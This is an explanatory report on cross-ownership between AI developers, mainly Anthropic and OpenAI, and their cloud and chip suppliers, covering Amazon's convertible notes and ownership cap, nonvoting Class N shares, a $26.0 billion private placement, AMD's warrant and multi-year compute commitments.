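# Cross-ownership and independence in AI developers' partnerships with cloud and chip firms

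## The companies involved and the ties between them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are American AI developers, also called labs. Both train general-purpose "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. They rent much of their computing capacity from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and buy or lease processors from chip firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Most of these suppliers also own shares in one or both developers. The three cloud providers resell developers' models to their customers and build rival models.

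The best evidence on these arrangements is the prospectus, the disclosure document for a sale of shares, that Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026), but by mid-November it had published nothing comparable. Outsiders therefore rely on announcements and press reports for OpenAI's side, and these tend to give the headline sum and leave out the conditions.

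### Why the developers needed backers with computing power

AI developers pay for computing both to train a frontier model and to run it. To train the model, a developer processes an enormous quantity of text and other data on many thousands of processors for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. After that, every answer takes more processor time, so the bill grows with the number of customers. A large data centre takes years to plan and build, and a developer has to commit to paying for capacity long before it knows what the models trained there will earn.

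Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $895.4 billion of compute commitments, which are contracts to buy a minimum amount of computing capacity over several years (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that quarter's pace, covering the commitments would take all of Anthropic's revenue for about thirteen years.

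The comparison is a little unfair, since the payments are due over many years and revenue has grown very fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue growth from the second quarter to the third at 45% and treats it as a disappointment. But the commitments make sense only if growth continues, and someone has to bear the risk that it stops. Computing costs can also determine whether a quarter is profitable. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which Rijo attributes to about $5 billion of short-term computing capacity.

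Anthropic was not short of cash, though. By Mowshowitz's count it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive. The outside money seems to serve more to back promises about future capacity than to cover past losses. OpenAI's finances were tighter when it placed a very large order for AMD processors in October 2025. Press reports put its revenue for the first half of that year at about $4.3 billion and its cash burn at $2.5 billion, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that it was not yet clear how OpenAI would pay.

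Ordinary investors have supplied a great deal of cash, but they cannot supply processors. Those listed in KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* range from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led a $124 million round in 2021, to the venture firms that led a $65 billion round five years later.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff found that the cloud providers had given the developers large amounts of discounted computing as well as money, and that the developers had promised in return to spend billions on their investors' clouds. When chips are scarce, early access to them may be worth more than the cash. FTC staff quoted a document in which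 an employee of one cloud provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding GPUs, the graphics processors on which developers train most models.

The suppliers had their own reasons for these partnerships. One cloud provider told the FTC that the information it received amounted to a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Staff at another argued internally that the company would miss the chance to learn if it waited for its own models to mature, and that it could learn faster from a partner. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, interprets the stakes as hedges, because a supplier whose own model loses still owns part of the winner. That explanation fits Google and Amazon, which both sell models that compete with Claude, better than it fits Nvidia. Nvidia's main business is selling processors to nearly every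 company in the race, so its more obvious motive is to increase demand for chips. Some of the money that suppliers invest also comes back to them as orders, which critics call circular financing.

Whether suppliers are a developer's main backers depends on the developer. Amazon and Google had put about $41 billion into Anthropic before its shares began trading, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (2026). If that sum and Mowshowitz's total are comparable, it is less than a third of what Anthropic had raised, so the two are its leading strategic investors (shareholders with a business interest of their own in the company) but far from its only source of money. Suppliers account for a larger share of OpenAI's recent funding. Amazon and Nvidia pledged $80 billion of the $122 billion round described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion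 After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), although much of Amazon's share depends on conditions that OpenAI had not yet met.

### Six ties, and who has them

A partner can stand in six different relations to a developer, often in several at once.

A *shareholder* owns part of the developer and gains when its value rises. Shares do not always carry a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the company's nonvoting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners". A *lender* has a claim to repayment. Many loans in this industry are convertible notes, which the holder can turn into shares on agreed terms. A loan does not have to involve cash. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to take notes instead of rent, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

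A *supplier* provides chips or computing capacity. A *reseller* offers the developer's models through its own cloud service and keeps a fee on each sale. A *customer* buys the developer's models for its own staff or products. Amazon counts as a customer of Anthropic because it pays for Claude, even though Anthropic is also a customer of Amazon's data centres. A *competitor* sells its own general models to the same buyers, as Google does with Gemini, Amazon with Nova, and the rocket company SpaceX with Grok.

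The table shows the ties as of 20 November 2026. A tick marks an established tie, and a circle marks one that is indirect or unsettled. A blank means that no tie has been confirmed, though one may exist. The last column covers only firms whose general models compete directly with Claude or ChatGPT.

| Partner | Developer | Shareholder | Lender | Supplier | Reseller | Customer | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
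| Amazon | Anthropic | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Amazon | OpenAI | ✓ | | ✓ | ○ | | ✓ |
| Google | Anthropic | ✓ | ○ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Google | OpenAI | | | ○ | | | ✓ |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | ✓ | | ○ | | | |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| AMD | Anthropic | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| AMD | OpenAI | | | ✓ | | | |
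| Broadcom | Anthropic | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Broadcom | OpenAI | | | ○ | | | |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | | | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| SpaceX | OpenAI | | | | | | ✓ |

Amazon has all six ties to Anthropic. Google may have them too. The prospectus lists Google's financing agreement among its exhibits, along with those of Amazon and Broadcom, but a financing agreement could be a promise to buy shares rather than a loan. Anthropic writes, in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It also warns of conflicts of interest that it may be unable to foresee or reduce.

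Nvidia has a circle for Anthropic because its processors reach Anthropic largely inside data centres that other companies run. Amazon supplies OpenAI with capacity, but its role as a seller of OpenAI's models is less settled and also has a circle, as do Google's and Broadcom's supply ties to OpenAI. The OpenAI rows have fewer ticks than the Anthropic rows partly because of these unsettled ties, so the lower count does not show that OpenAI is the more independent of the two.

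SpaceX is unusual because it has no known stake in Anthropic and builds a rival model, yet rents Anthropic an entire data centre, Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. By October 2026, Anthropic had become SpaceX's largest customer, according to another Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Two companies can depend on each other without either owning a share in the other, so a study of shareholdings alone would miss some of the strongest ties in the industry.

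### What "cross-ownership" can mean

Writers use the word "cross-ownership" for at least three arrangements, and they work differently.

The most common tie is a one-way minority stake. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, which has no known stake in Google. Google makes a margin when Anthropic rents computing capacity from it, and the stake means Google also gains if that capacity helps Anthropic grow. This gives Google some reason to offer good terms and some reason to prefer that the business not go to Amazon. But Google also wants to sell Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's models, and it is hard to predict from the shareholding alone which of these interests will win.

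In the strict sense, cross-ownership means that two companies own shares in each other, so a rise or fall in the value of one moves the value of the other in the same direction. Strict examples are rare among AI developers and their partners. The closest involves Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's leading investors, which set up Thrive Holdings to start and buy companies that could profit from AI. OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings in December 2025, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025). This still falls short of the strict definition because Thrive Capital and Thrive Holdings are affiliated but legally separate, and OpenAI's stake is in Thrive Holdings rather than in its investor.

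In most known cases where a developer and its cloud or chip supplier are linked by shareholding, only one owns shares in the other, and the owner is not always the supplier. OpenAI received stock in its cloud supplier CoreWeave (2025) as part of a contract between them. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy AMD shares at a fixed price, which OpenAI earns in stages as it installs AMD's processors. This is not a mutual holding either, because a warrant is not itself a shareholding and AMD has no confirmed stake in OpenAI. AMD now owns shares in Anthropic, so if OpenAI uses its warrant, it will own part of a company that owns part of its main rival.

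Common ownership means that one investor holds stakes in two or more competing firms. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon all own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Financial investors also hold stakes in both. ICONIQ Capital led or co-led two of Anthropic's rounds and, according to KSL, is also an investor in OpenAI. The concern is that an investor in both companies would prefer them to compete less hard. If Anthropic takes a customer from OpenAI by cutting its price, an investor in OpenAI alone loses. An investor in both loses on one stake and gains on the other, but may lose overall because the customer now pays less.

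It is unclear how far this worry applies. An investor needs some way to act on its preference, and a holder of nonvoting shares cannot do so by voting. It might instead use contracts, conversations or control over scarce capacity. Microsoft and Nvidia each hold stakes in both developers, but this does not prove that either has tried to act on such a preference. A supplier with shares in both developers also profits when they compete to buy more capacity. The usual theory of common ownership, which is built around price competition, tends to leave out this incentive.

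### From exclusive pairs to shared investors

The first of these partnerships began in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and supplied the cloud capacity OpenAI used to train its models. Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic in 2023 and signed cloud contracts with it. At that point, the partnerships fell into two camps, one around OpenAI and the other around Anthropic. The FTC opened a study of the three partnerships in January 2024, and its staff later reported that total investment in them was more than $20 billion.

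That division broke down within about four months. On 18 November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia committed money to Anthropic, which agreed to buy capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to the chronology in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft was already OpenAI's largest backer. In February 2026 Amazon, already a backer of Anthropic, committed money to OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round* names Amazon as the biggest contributor, followed by Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. OpenAI also agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips, RTÉ reported. Microsoft was absent from the first announcement, but Converge Digest lists it among the participants in the completed round. Of the three big cloud providers, only Google had invested in Anthropic but had no known stake in OpenAI.

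Anthropic added suppliers through the spring and summer of 2026. It signed agreements for new capacity with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom together, and with SpaceX, and listed them in a funding statement that one of its investors, the Singapore state fund GIC, also published. Amazon remained its primary cloud provider and training partner, while Claude was on sale through all three of the largest clouds. *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports a July agreement under which AMD would supply processors and possibly make an equity investment. Having more suppliers leaves a developer less exposed to any one of them, but here it also increased the number of companies that were both suppliers and shareholders.

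Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Alongside the public sale, Anthropic sold nonvoting shares privately to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Micron makes memory chips, and TSMC manufactures processors that other firms design. The addition of these two extended Anthropic's strategic investors beyond sellers of computing capacity to makers of computer parts. Amazon did not buy shares in the private sale, but it already held the largest stake of any cloud provider.

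These ties raise three questions. The first is whether a developer chooses a supplier or sales channel for its price and quality, or because the supplier is also an owner. The second is who decides who gets restricted models, which a developer offers only to approved users because of the harm they could do, as Anthropic does through its security programme Project Glasswing. Shareholders and suppliers might get such models earlier than an outsider with an equal need. The third is when a partnership can fairly be called independent, since a developer may give its suppliers no votes and still rely on them for capacity, credit and sales.

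## Shares, convertible notes and warrants

Suppliers have invested in AI developers by buying shares, by making loans that convert into shares, and by promising more money if certain targets are met. In AMD's deal with OpenAI, OpenAI instead received a warrant to buy AMD shares. The terms of these deals explain some apparent contradictions, such as Amazon holding 14.6% of Anthropic despite a 12% cap.

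### Class N, the share without a vote

Anyone who buys Anthropic's listed stock gets Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while strategic investors get Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the two classes differ only in voting and conversion. Class N holders therefore have the same claim on dividends and on the company's value, but can vote only where the law requires it.

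A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold a million shares to a pension fund, the fund would get a million votes. Amazon could not get those votes by moving the shares to a subsidiary, because a subsidiary is an affiliate. The rule also protects the resale price, since a buyer who receives an ordinary voting share has no reason to ask for a discount. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote through a special share, so a large sale by Amazon would affect the balance among the other shareholders more than control of the company.

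Just before the listing, Amazon held 34% of Anthropic's Class N shares, according to a Bloomberg report that Siegler quotes in *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back* (2026). That implies about 5.6 billion Class N shares in total, or more than two-fifths of all Anthropic's stock. Amazon and Google together hold roughly two-thirds of the class, and each owns more of Anthropic than the company's seven co-founders combined, who have about 12.8%.

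The investor-suppliers' lack of votes also affects what Anthropic has to disclose. Its prospectus has sections on principal shareholders and on dealings with related parties, and Anthropic defines both groups by their voting securities. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that this leaves the investor-suppliers out of the sections meant to show such relationships. The section on principal shareholders therefore omits the two largest owners.

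### Amazon's notes, step by step

Amazon's stake in Anthropic began as debt. Amazon paid $8 billion for the company's convertible notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the conversion price as about $2.09 a share for the 2023 notes and $5.05 for the 2024 notes. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83. Each $1,000 of the 2023 notes could therefore convert into about 478 shares, worth nearly $40,000 at the listing.

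The arrangement suited an early backer. Amazon would have been a creditor with a claim ahead of the shareholders if Anthropic had failed, and it could take shares at the old price if Anthropic succeeded. Anthropic got cash without immediately acquiring a very large shareholder. Siegler thinks Anthropic wanted this because it needed the money but hoped to avoid the relationship that OpenAI had with Microsoft.

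Amazon later exchanged some notes for preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares if a company is wound up. It also bought another $10 billion of preferred stock across two funding rounds, which took its total investment to $18 billion. When Anthropic listed, three things happened to this position, according to the final prospectus figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026):

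1. Amazon's preferred stock became about 1.64 billion Class N shares.
2. Amazon still had notes with $6.2 billion of principal, convertible into 1.84 billion Class N shares at an average of about $3.37 each. Notes covering 293 million of those shares converted.
3. The other notes, covering 1.55 billion shares, became "rollover notes". These convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under Amazon's ownership cap, and Anthropic must repay in cash any that remain at maturity.

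After the listing, Amazon held 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of Anthropic, worth about $161 billion at $83 a share. Converting all the remaining notes would raise its holding to 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6%. The additional 1.55 billion shares would be worth about $128 billion at the same price.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, puts the two companies' combined paper gain at roughly $260 billion and says this excludes the unconverted notes. Including them brings the gain to about $385 billion.

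### How a 12% cap fits a 14.6% holding

Amazon can convert notes only while its stake in Anthropic stays at or below 12%. Google's cap is 14.99%. Amazon's reported holding was above its cap on the first day of trading, so the holding and the cap must be percentages of different totals.

The 14.6% figure is Amazon's shares divided by the 13.22 billion shares outstanding just after the offering and the private sale to suppliers. Companies have usually also promised many shares that they have not yet issued. Anthropic owes stock to employees, to charities under a donation-matching scheme, to sellers of businesses it has bought and to Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors added all the shares owed to those outstanding and arrived at 18.14 billion.

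| Total used | Shares in total | Amazon's shares | Amazon's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding at listing | 13.22 billion | 1.94 billion | 14.6% |
| Outstanding after the underwriters' extra purchase | 13.37 billion | 1.94 billion | 14.5% |
| Outstanding plus all of Amazon's notes | 14.77 billion | 3.48 billion | 23.6% |
| Total that would make Amazon's holding exactly 12% | 16.14 billion | 1.94 billion | 12.0% |
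| All issued and promised shares, notes not converted | 18.14 billion | 1.94 billion | 10.7% |
| All issued and promised shares, notes converted | 18.14 billion | 3.48 billion | 19.2% |

Amazon converted only some of its notes, which suggests that it stopped at the cap. If so, the cap is calculated from a total of about 16.1 billion shares. That is well above the number outstanding and well below the widest count, so the formula probably includes only some of the promised shares. The exact formula is unconfirmed, and it might instead exclude some of Amazon's own shares, which would also allow a 14.6% holding.

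Adding percentages based on different share totals can exaggerate the suppliers' combined ownership. Siegler adds Amazon's fully converted stake to the current stakes of Google, Nvidia and Microsoft and gets 42.5%, which he describes as nearly half the company. But if Amazon converted everything, there would be more shares and everyone else's percentage would fall, with Google's going from 13.4% to 12.0%. Using the same share total for all four companies, and Siegler's estimates for Nvidia and Microsoft, gives a combined stake of about 40%.

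The 12% cap restricts Amazon less than it seems to, because it limits only how many shares Amazon can hold at one time, and Amazon keeps the value of the rest through its notes. If Amazon sold some shares, more notes could convert. Over several years it could receive all its shares without ever holding them all at once. Waiting for Anthropic to issue new shares to others would be much slower, since the total would have to reach about 29 billion before Amazon could hold all 3.48 billion of its shares under the cap.

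Amazon can also waive the cap, or at least could have done so for the listing. Anthropic writes in the prospectus that Amazon "has elected not to waive" it, while Bloomberg describes an agreement not to, which would bind Amazon more firmly than a choice it might reverse. Siegler supposes that Anthropic and regulators would both dislike a waiver. Still, the cap is weak protection for Anthropic because Amazon may be able to lift it, and Amazon's lack of votes probably does more to keep it from controlling Anthropic.

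This arrangement ends when the notes mature. If the cash repayment covers only principal and interest, Amazon would receive a few billion dollars instead of shares worth more than $100 billion, so it would have a strong reason to sell shares or waive the cap before maturity.

The notes may also explain why Amazon stayed out of the private sale. Any share it bought there for $83 would have counted toward the cap, leaving less room for shares it could get by converting notes at an average of $3.37.

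### One set of notes, two values

On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before the listing, Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion. Anthropic, which must record the same notes as debt, valued them at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found the $15.7 billion gap by comparing the two companies' filings. Amazon's figure equals about $79.44 for each share the notes could convert into, and Anthropic's equals about $70.91.

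Neither company had a market price to use, so both had to estimate fair value, roughly the price that the notes would fetch between willing parties on that date. The holder estimates what a buyer would pay for the notes, while the issuer estimates what it would have to pay someone to take over the obligation. Their estimates can differ if they expect different listing prices or assign different probabilities to the listing going ahead. Amazon disclosed that "anticipated securities offerings" were among its inputs.

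An issuer's estimate also reflects its own credit, because a loan is worth less if the borrower may not repay it. Credit risk seems to explain little of this gap. The notes had only $6.2 billion of principal, so more than half the difference would remain even if Anthropic had treated all the principal as lost. Nearly all of the notes' value came from the shares, so the likelier cause is a disagreement over what those shares would sell for. A difference of about one-eighth is not very surprising for a company that had not yet listed, but Cape Fear Advisors considers the size of the gap unexplained. The public offering then priced the shares above both estimates.

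The gap is wider in Amazon's accounts, where the company valued the notes at $79.44 a share and its Anthropic preferred stock at $56.40 on the same day. Amazon re-estimates the value of the notes every quarter but leaves the preferred stock near the price of the last sale it observed. That sale was the May and June funding round, at $58.90 a share after adjusting for a later split. At the notes' price, the preferred stock would have been worth about $38 billion more.

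Anthropic records a rise in the value of the notes as a loss, because the shares it owes Amazon are worth more. These charges came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. For the first half of the year, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. It attributed $72.4 billion of that loss to revaluing notes and similar instruments, which cost it no cash.

### The $26.0 billion private placement

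Seven suppliers each committed a fixed dollar amount to buy Anthropic's Class N shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. They committed before anyone knew the listing price, so the number of shares each would get depended on that price, which was later set at $83 in the public offering. Anthropic completed the placement and the public offering by 20 November, and the suppliers received 313.3 million shares for about $26.0 billion.

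The promises were separate, so no buyer had to cover for another. The promises also depended on the public offering, which would have gone ahead without them.

Demand pushed the share price above $74, the middle of the range that Anthropic had first announced. The seven suppliers' allocations were fixed in dollars, so they received 38 million fewer shares than they would have at $74. Amazon's notes represented a fixed number of shares, so the same rise added about $16.6 billion to their value.

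| Buyer | Payment | Class N shares | Link to an earlier commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Option in its March 2026 financing agreement |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Possibly a 2025 agreement to invest up to $10 billion |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | Part of up to $5.0 billion under its July 2026 supply agreement |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | |
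| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | |

A blank in the last column means only that no link is confirmed. The suppliers had already offered much of the $26.0 billion. Google's purchase reduced the amount available to Anthropic under a separate Google financing facility by the same sum, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). AMD was meeting part of its July promise. Together, Google and AMD account for $12.5 billion. If Nvidia was also carrying out its 2025 agreement, the total rises to $22.5 billion, leaving only $3.5 billion of the placement with no known connection to an earlier promise.

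The Nvidia link is an inference by Cape Fear Advisors, and estimates of Nvidia's stake in Anthropic depend on whether it is correct. Nvidia's new shares amount to 0.9% of Anthropic. Siegler also counts an earlier $10 billion investment and estimates Nvidia's stake at 2.5% to 3.5%. If the November purchase was instead the first use of the 2025 agreement, Nvidia may own little more than the 0.9%.

All seven suppliers paid the public price, so there is no sign that Anthropic sold them shares cheaply. Anthropic also saved about $176 million in fees because it paid the underwriters nothing on the placement. But a supplier that pays full price for stock can still get a good or bad deal on the hardware, and AMD agreed to invest in the same document in which it agreed to supply processors.

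The placement shares are not subject to a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for some months after a listing. Investors who own shares before a listing often accept one. Securities law does, however, restrict resale of the placement shares to the public.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) describes a further condition on Google's purchase. If the full $10 billion would have taken Google over a contractual ownership threshold, Google would have received fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a rollover note. The condition was not triggered, and Google bought its full allotment, ending up with 1.77 billion shares, or 13.4% of Anthropic, worth about $147 billion at $83 a share.

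This condition also helps to settle whether Google is a lender to Anthropic. Google's agreement provides for notes, and part of its existing stake came from notes it had converted, according to Technopolis News. But Amazon owned every Anthropic note outstanding on 30 September, so on that date Google was a past lender that might lend again under its agreement.

### OpenAI's shareholders and AMD's warrant

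The evidence on OpenAI's owners is much weaker than that on Anthropic's, because Anthropic has published exact figures for its largest holders' shares. The OpenAI percentages below are estimates that Siegler published in March 2026, based partly on announcements and partly on his own arithmetic. They could be off by several percentage points by now.

Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, which turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The funding round that began in February 2026 diluted that stake. If new investors put in $120 billion and the company is worth $850 billion afterwards, they own about 14% of it, and existing shareholders who bought nothing keep about 86% of their former percentage. Without buying shares in the round, Microsoft would own roughly 23%. Microsoft did join the completed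 round, so its stake may be somewhat larger, but the size of its purchase is unclear.

Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in the same round. It paid $15 billion up front for about 1.8% of OpenAI and promised the other $35 billion if certain conditions are met. It would own about 5.9% if it invested the full sum on the same terms. Nvidia invested $30 billion for about 3.5%, and an earlier purchase may bring its total to around 4%. Nvidia originally discussed investing up to $100 billion over time, which might have bought as much as 15%.

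Amazon and Microsoft each own stock in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but their stakes are very unequal. Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth more than ten times the $15 billion it had put into OpenAI, even before counting the notes. If Anthropic takes business from OpenAI, Amazon almost certainly gains as an investor. Microsoft is in the opposite position. Its stake in OpenAI would be worth nearly $200 billion on Siegler's estimate, against perhaps $16 billion in Anthropic. The worry that a common owner wants both companies to compete less applies best to an investor with similar amounts in each. Among the large suppliers, that is most likely to be Nvidia, whose two stakes may be similar in size if Siegler's higher estimate is right.

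AMD's warrant gives OpenAI, the customer, a claim on its supplier, whereas the supplier usually receives a claim on the customer. A warrant holder who can buy a share for $1 when the market price is $100 gains $99 by doing so. Because OpenAI earns the warrant by installing AMD's processors, the warrant works much like a volume discount that AMD pays in stock. The discount grows if investors respond to OpenAI's orders by pushing up AMD's share price.

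AMD has used shares in two ways to win orders from rival developers. It offers OpenAI AMD stock, which will leave AMD's existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. It buys Anthropic stock with cash, and that stock may rise or fall in value. OpenAI's reward depends directly on how much AMD hardware it installs, whereas once Anthropic has received AMD's money, the share sale gives it no further reason to prefer AMD's chips, though the supply agreement may.

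### Money that depends on targets

Several of the largest sums in these partnerships have been promised but not yet invested. Rijo found in the contracts attached to the prospectus that Google has tied $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and that Amazon's further funding depends on computing capacity. Amazon used $5 billion of its $20 billion facility in this year's second funding round, leaving $15 billion. The facility expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to Amazon's quarterly report, as quoted by AllMind. If the November listing counts as one, Anthropic has until about May 2029 to qualify for the rest.

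Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and the units of capacity before it published the contracts, so outsiders can see that the conditions exist but cannot tell whether Anthropic will meet them easily.

A revenue target protects the investor, who pays only if the business is doing well, but it makes the money least reliable when the developer most needs it. If sales slowed, Anthropic would still owe for the capacity it had ordered, and Google could withhold funds that might have helped pay for it. A developer close to a target also has a reason to bring sales forward or to avoid decisions that would reduce revenue, such as holding back a model it had doubts about. Google can create these incentives without a vote by setting the target in the contract.

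A capacity target is different because the supplier may influence whether the developer meets it. If Amazon's money becomes available as its data centres start serving Anthropic, a delay in building them would also delay the funding. If the target instead measures how much capacity Anthropic agrees to take, the money rewards Anthropic for choosing Amazon over another supplier. These two arrangements have quite different implications for Anthropic's freedom to choose, but the public version of the contract does not make clear which one applies.

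Amazon's remaining $35 billion for OpenAI raises a similar problem. Siegler cites press reports suggesting that the conditions may include a stock-market listing or the achievement of artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. A listing is easy to verify, but someone would have to decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, and whoever had that power would have some control over the $35 billion.

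### Profits from a rising valuation

An investor can report a profit on shares it has not sold. When a funding round puts a higher price on Anthropic, Amazon raises the value of the preferred stock it already owns and counts the increase as income. It recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In the second quarter it marked up its preferred stock by another $50.5 billion. Amazon leaves gains on its convertible notes out of reported profit while it holds them, so these figures exclude most of the increase in the notes' value.

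The effect can also make a good quarter look poor. In the third quarter of 2026, operating income at Amazon's cloud business rose 55%, but the company's net income fell 2.4% to $20.7 billion. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon attributed the fall mainly to the $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic it had recorded in the same quarter of 2025. In the 2026 quarter, no new funding round raised the price, and the adjustment was only $39 million.

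According to Lichtenberg, Google's parent company, Alphabet, has reported a $117 billion unrealised gain on its private stake. Alphabet attributes its gains largely to "a private company" that it does not name.

These gains give a supplier's executives a reason to want Anthropic's valuation to rise, and to worry about anything that might lower it. Amazon also took part in a funding round that raised the value of its earlier holdings, though it probably had less influence on the price than this might suggest, since venture firms led the round and invested far more. Operating income excludes these gains, so readers can use it to judge Amazon's own business. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, largely because of AI infrastructure, and its Anthropic stake can help cover that shortfall only if Amazon sells some of it.

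Amazon's stake in Anthropic reduces its incentive to overcharge Anthropic for computing but does not remove it. If Amazon charges one extra dollar, it collects the dollar but loses about 15 cents through its 14.6% share of Anthropic's lost profit, or 24 cents if it counts all its notes.

If Amazon withheld capacity, however, and the shortage slowed Anthropic's growth and lowered its share price by 10% from $83, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its shares and almost $13 billion more on its notes. Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, but it has a large financial reason to keep Anthropic supplied, so the two companies' interests mostly agree on this point.

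## Compute contracts and the money that returns to investors

Anthropic has promised to spend far more with its largest investors than they have put into it. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft commit it to spending at least $276.2 billion, according to the amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Part of what these companies invest in Anthropic therefore comes back to them as sales. How much this matters depends on what the contracts require Anthropic to pay and whether it could pay without its investors' help.

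### How a compute commitment works

A developer that signs a compute commitment must pay the agreed minimum even if it uses less capacity. If it has promised to spend $10 billion and uses only $7 billion of capacity, it still owes the other $3 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic must make up any shortfall under its Google and Amazon contracts, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. The Microsoft contract also sets a minimum that applies however much Anthropic uses.

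| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | To May 2033 |

The Google minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year and the Amazon minimum $11 billion. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise as data centres open.

Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A fall in demand for Claude or a better offer from another cloud provider would not be enough. Presumably, neither would a decision to hold back a model on safety grounds, since Anthropic would still owe the minimum.

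Sean points out, however, that Anthropic pays only as the supplier delivers capacity, so if Google opens a data centre late, Anthropic's payments for it also start later. Anthropic can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft contract that cover capacity Microsoft never delivered. But it must pay for working processors even if it has no use for them.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are much less binding. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029, slightly less than its minimum with Google, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Once SpaceX is delivering all the capacity, Anthropic will owe about $3.1 billion a month, so its binding commitment at that point will be only the notice period's bill of about $9 billion. If SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic would have three months to replace the capacity.

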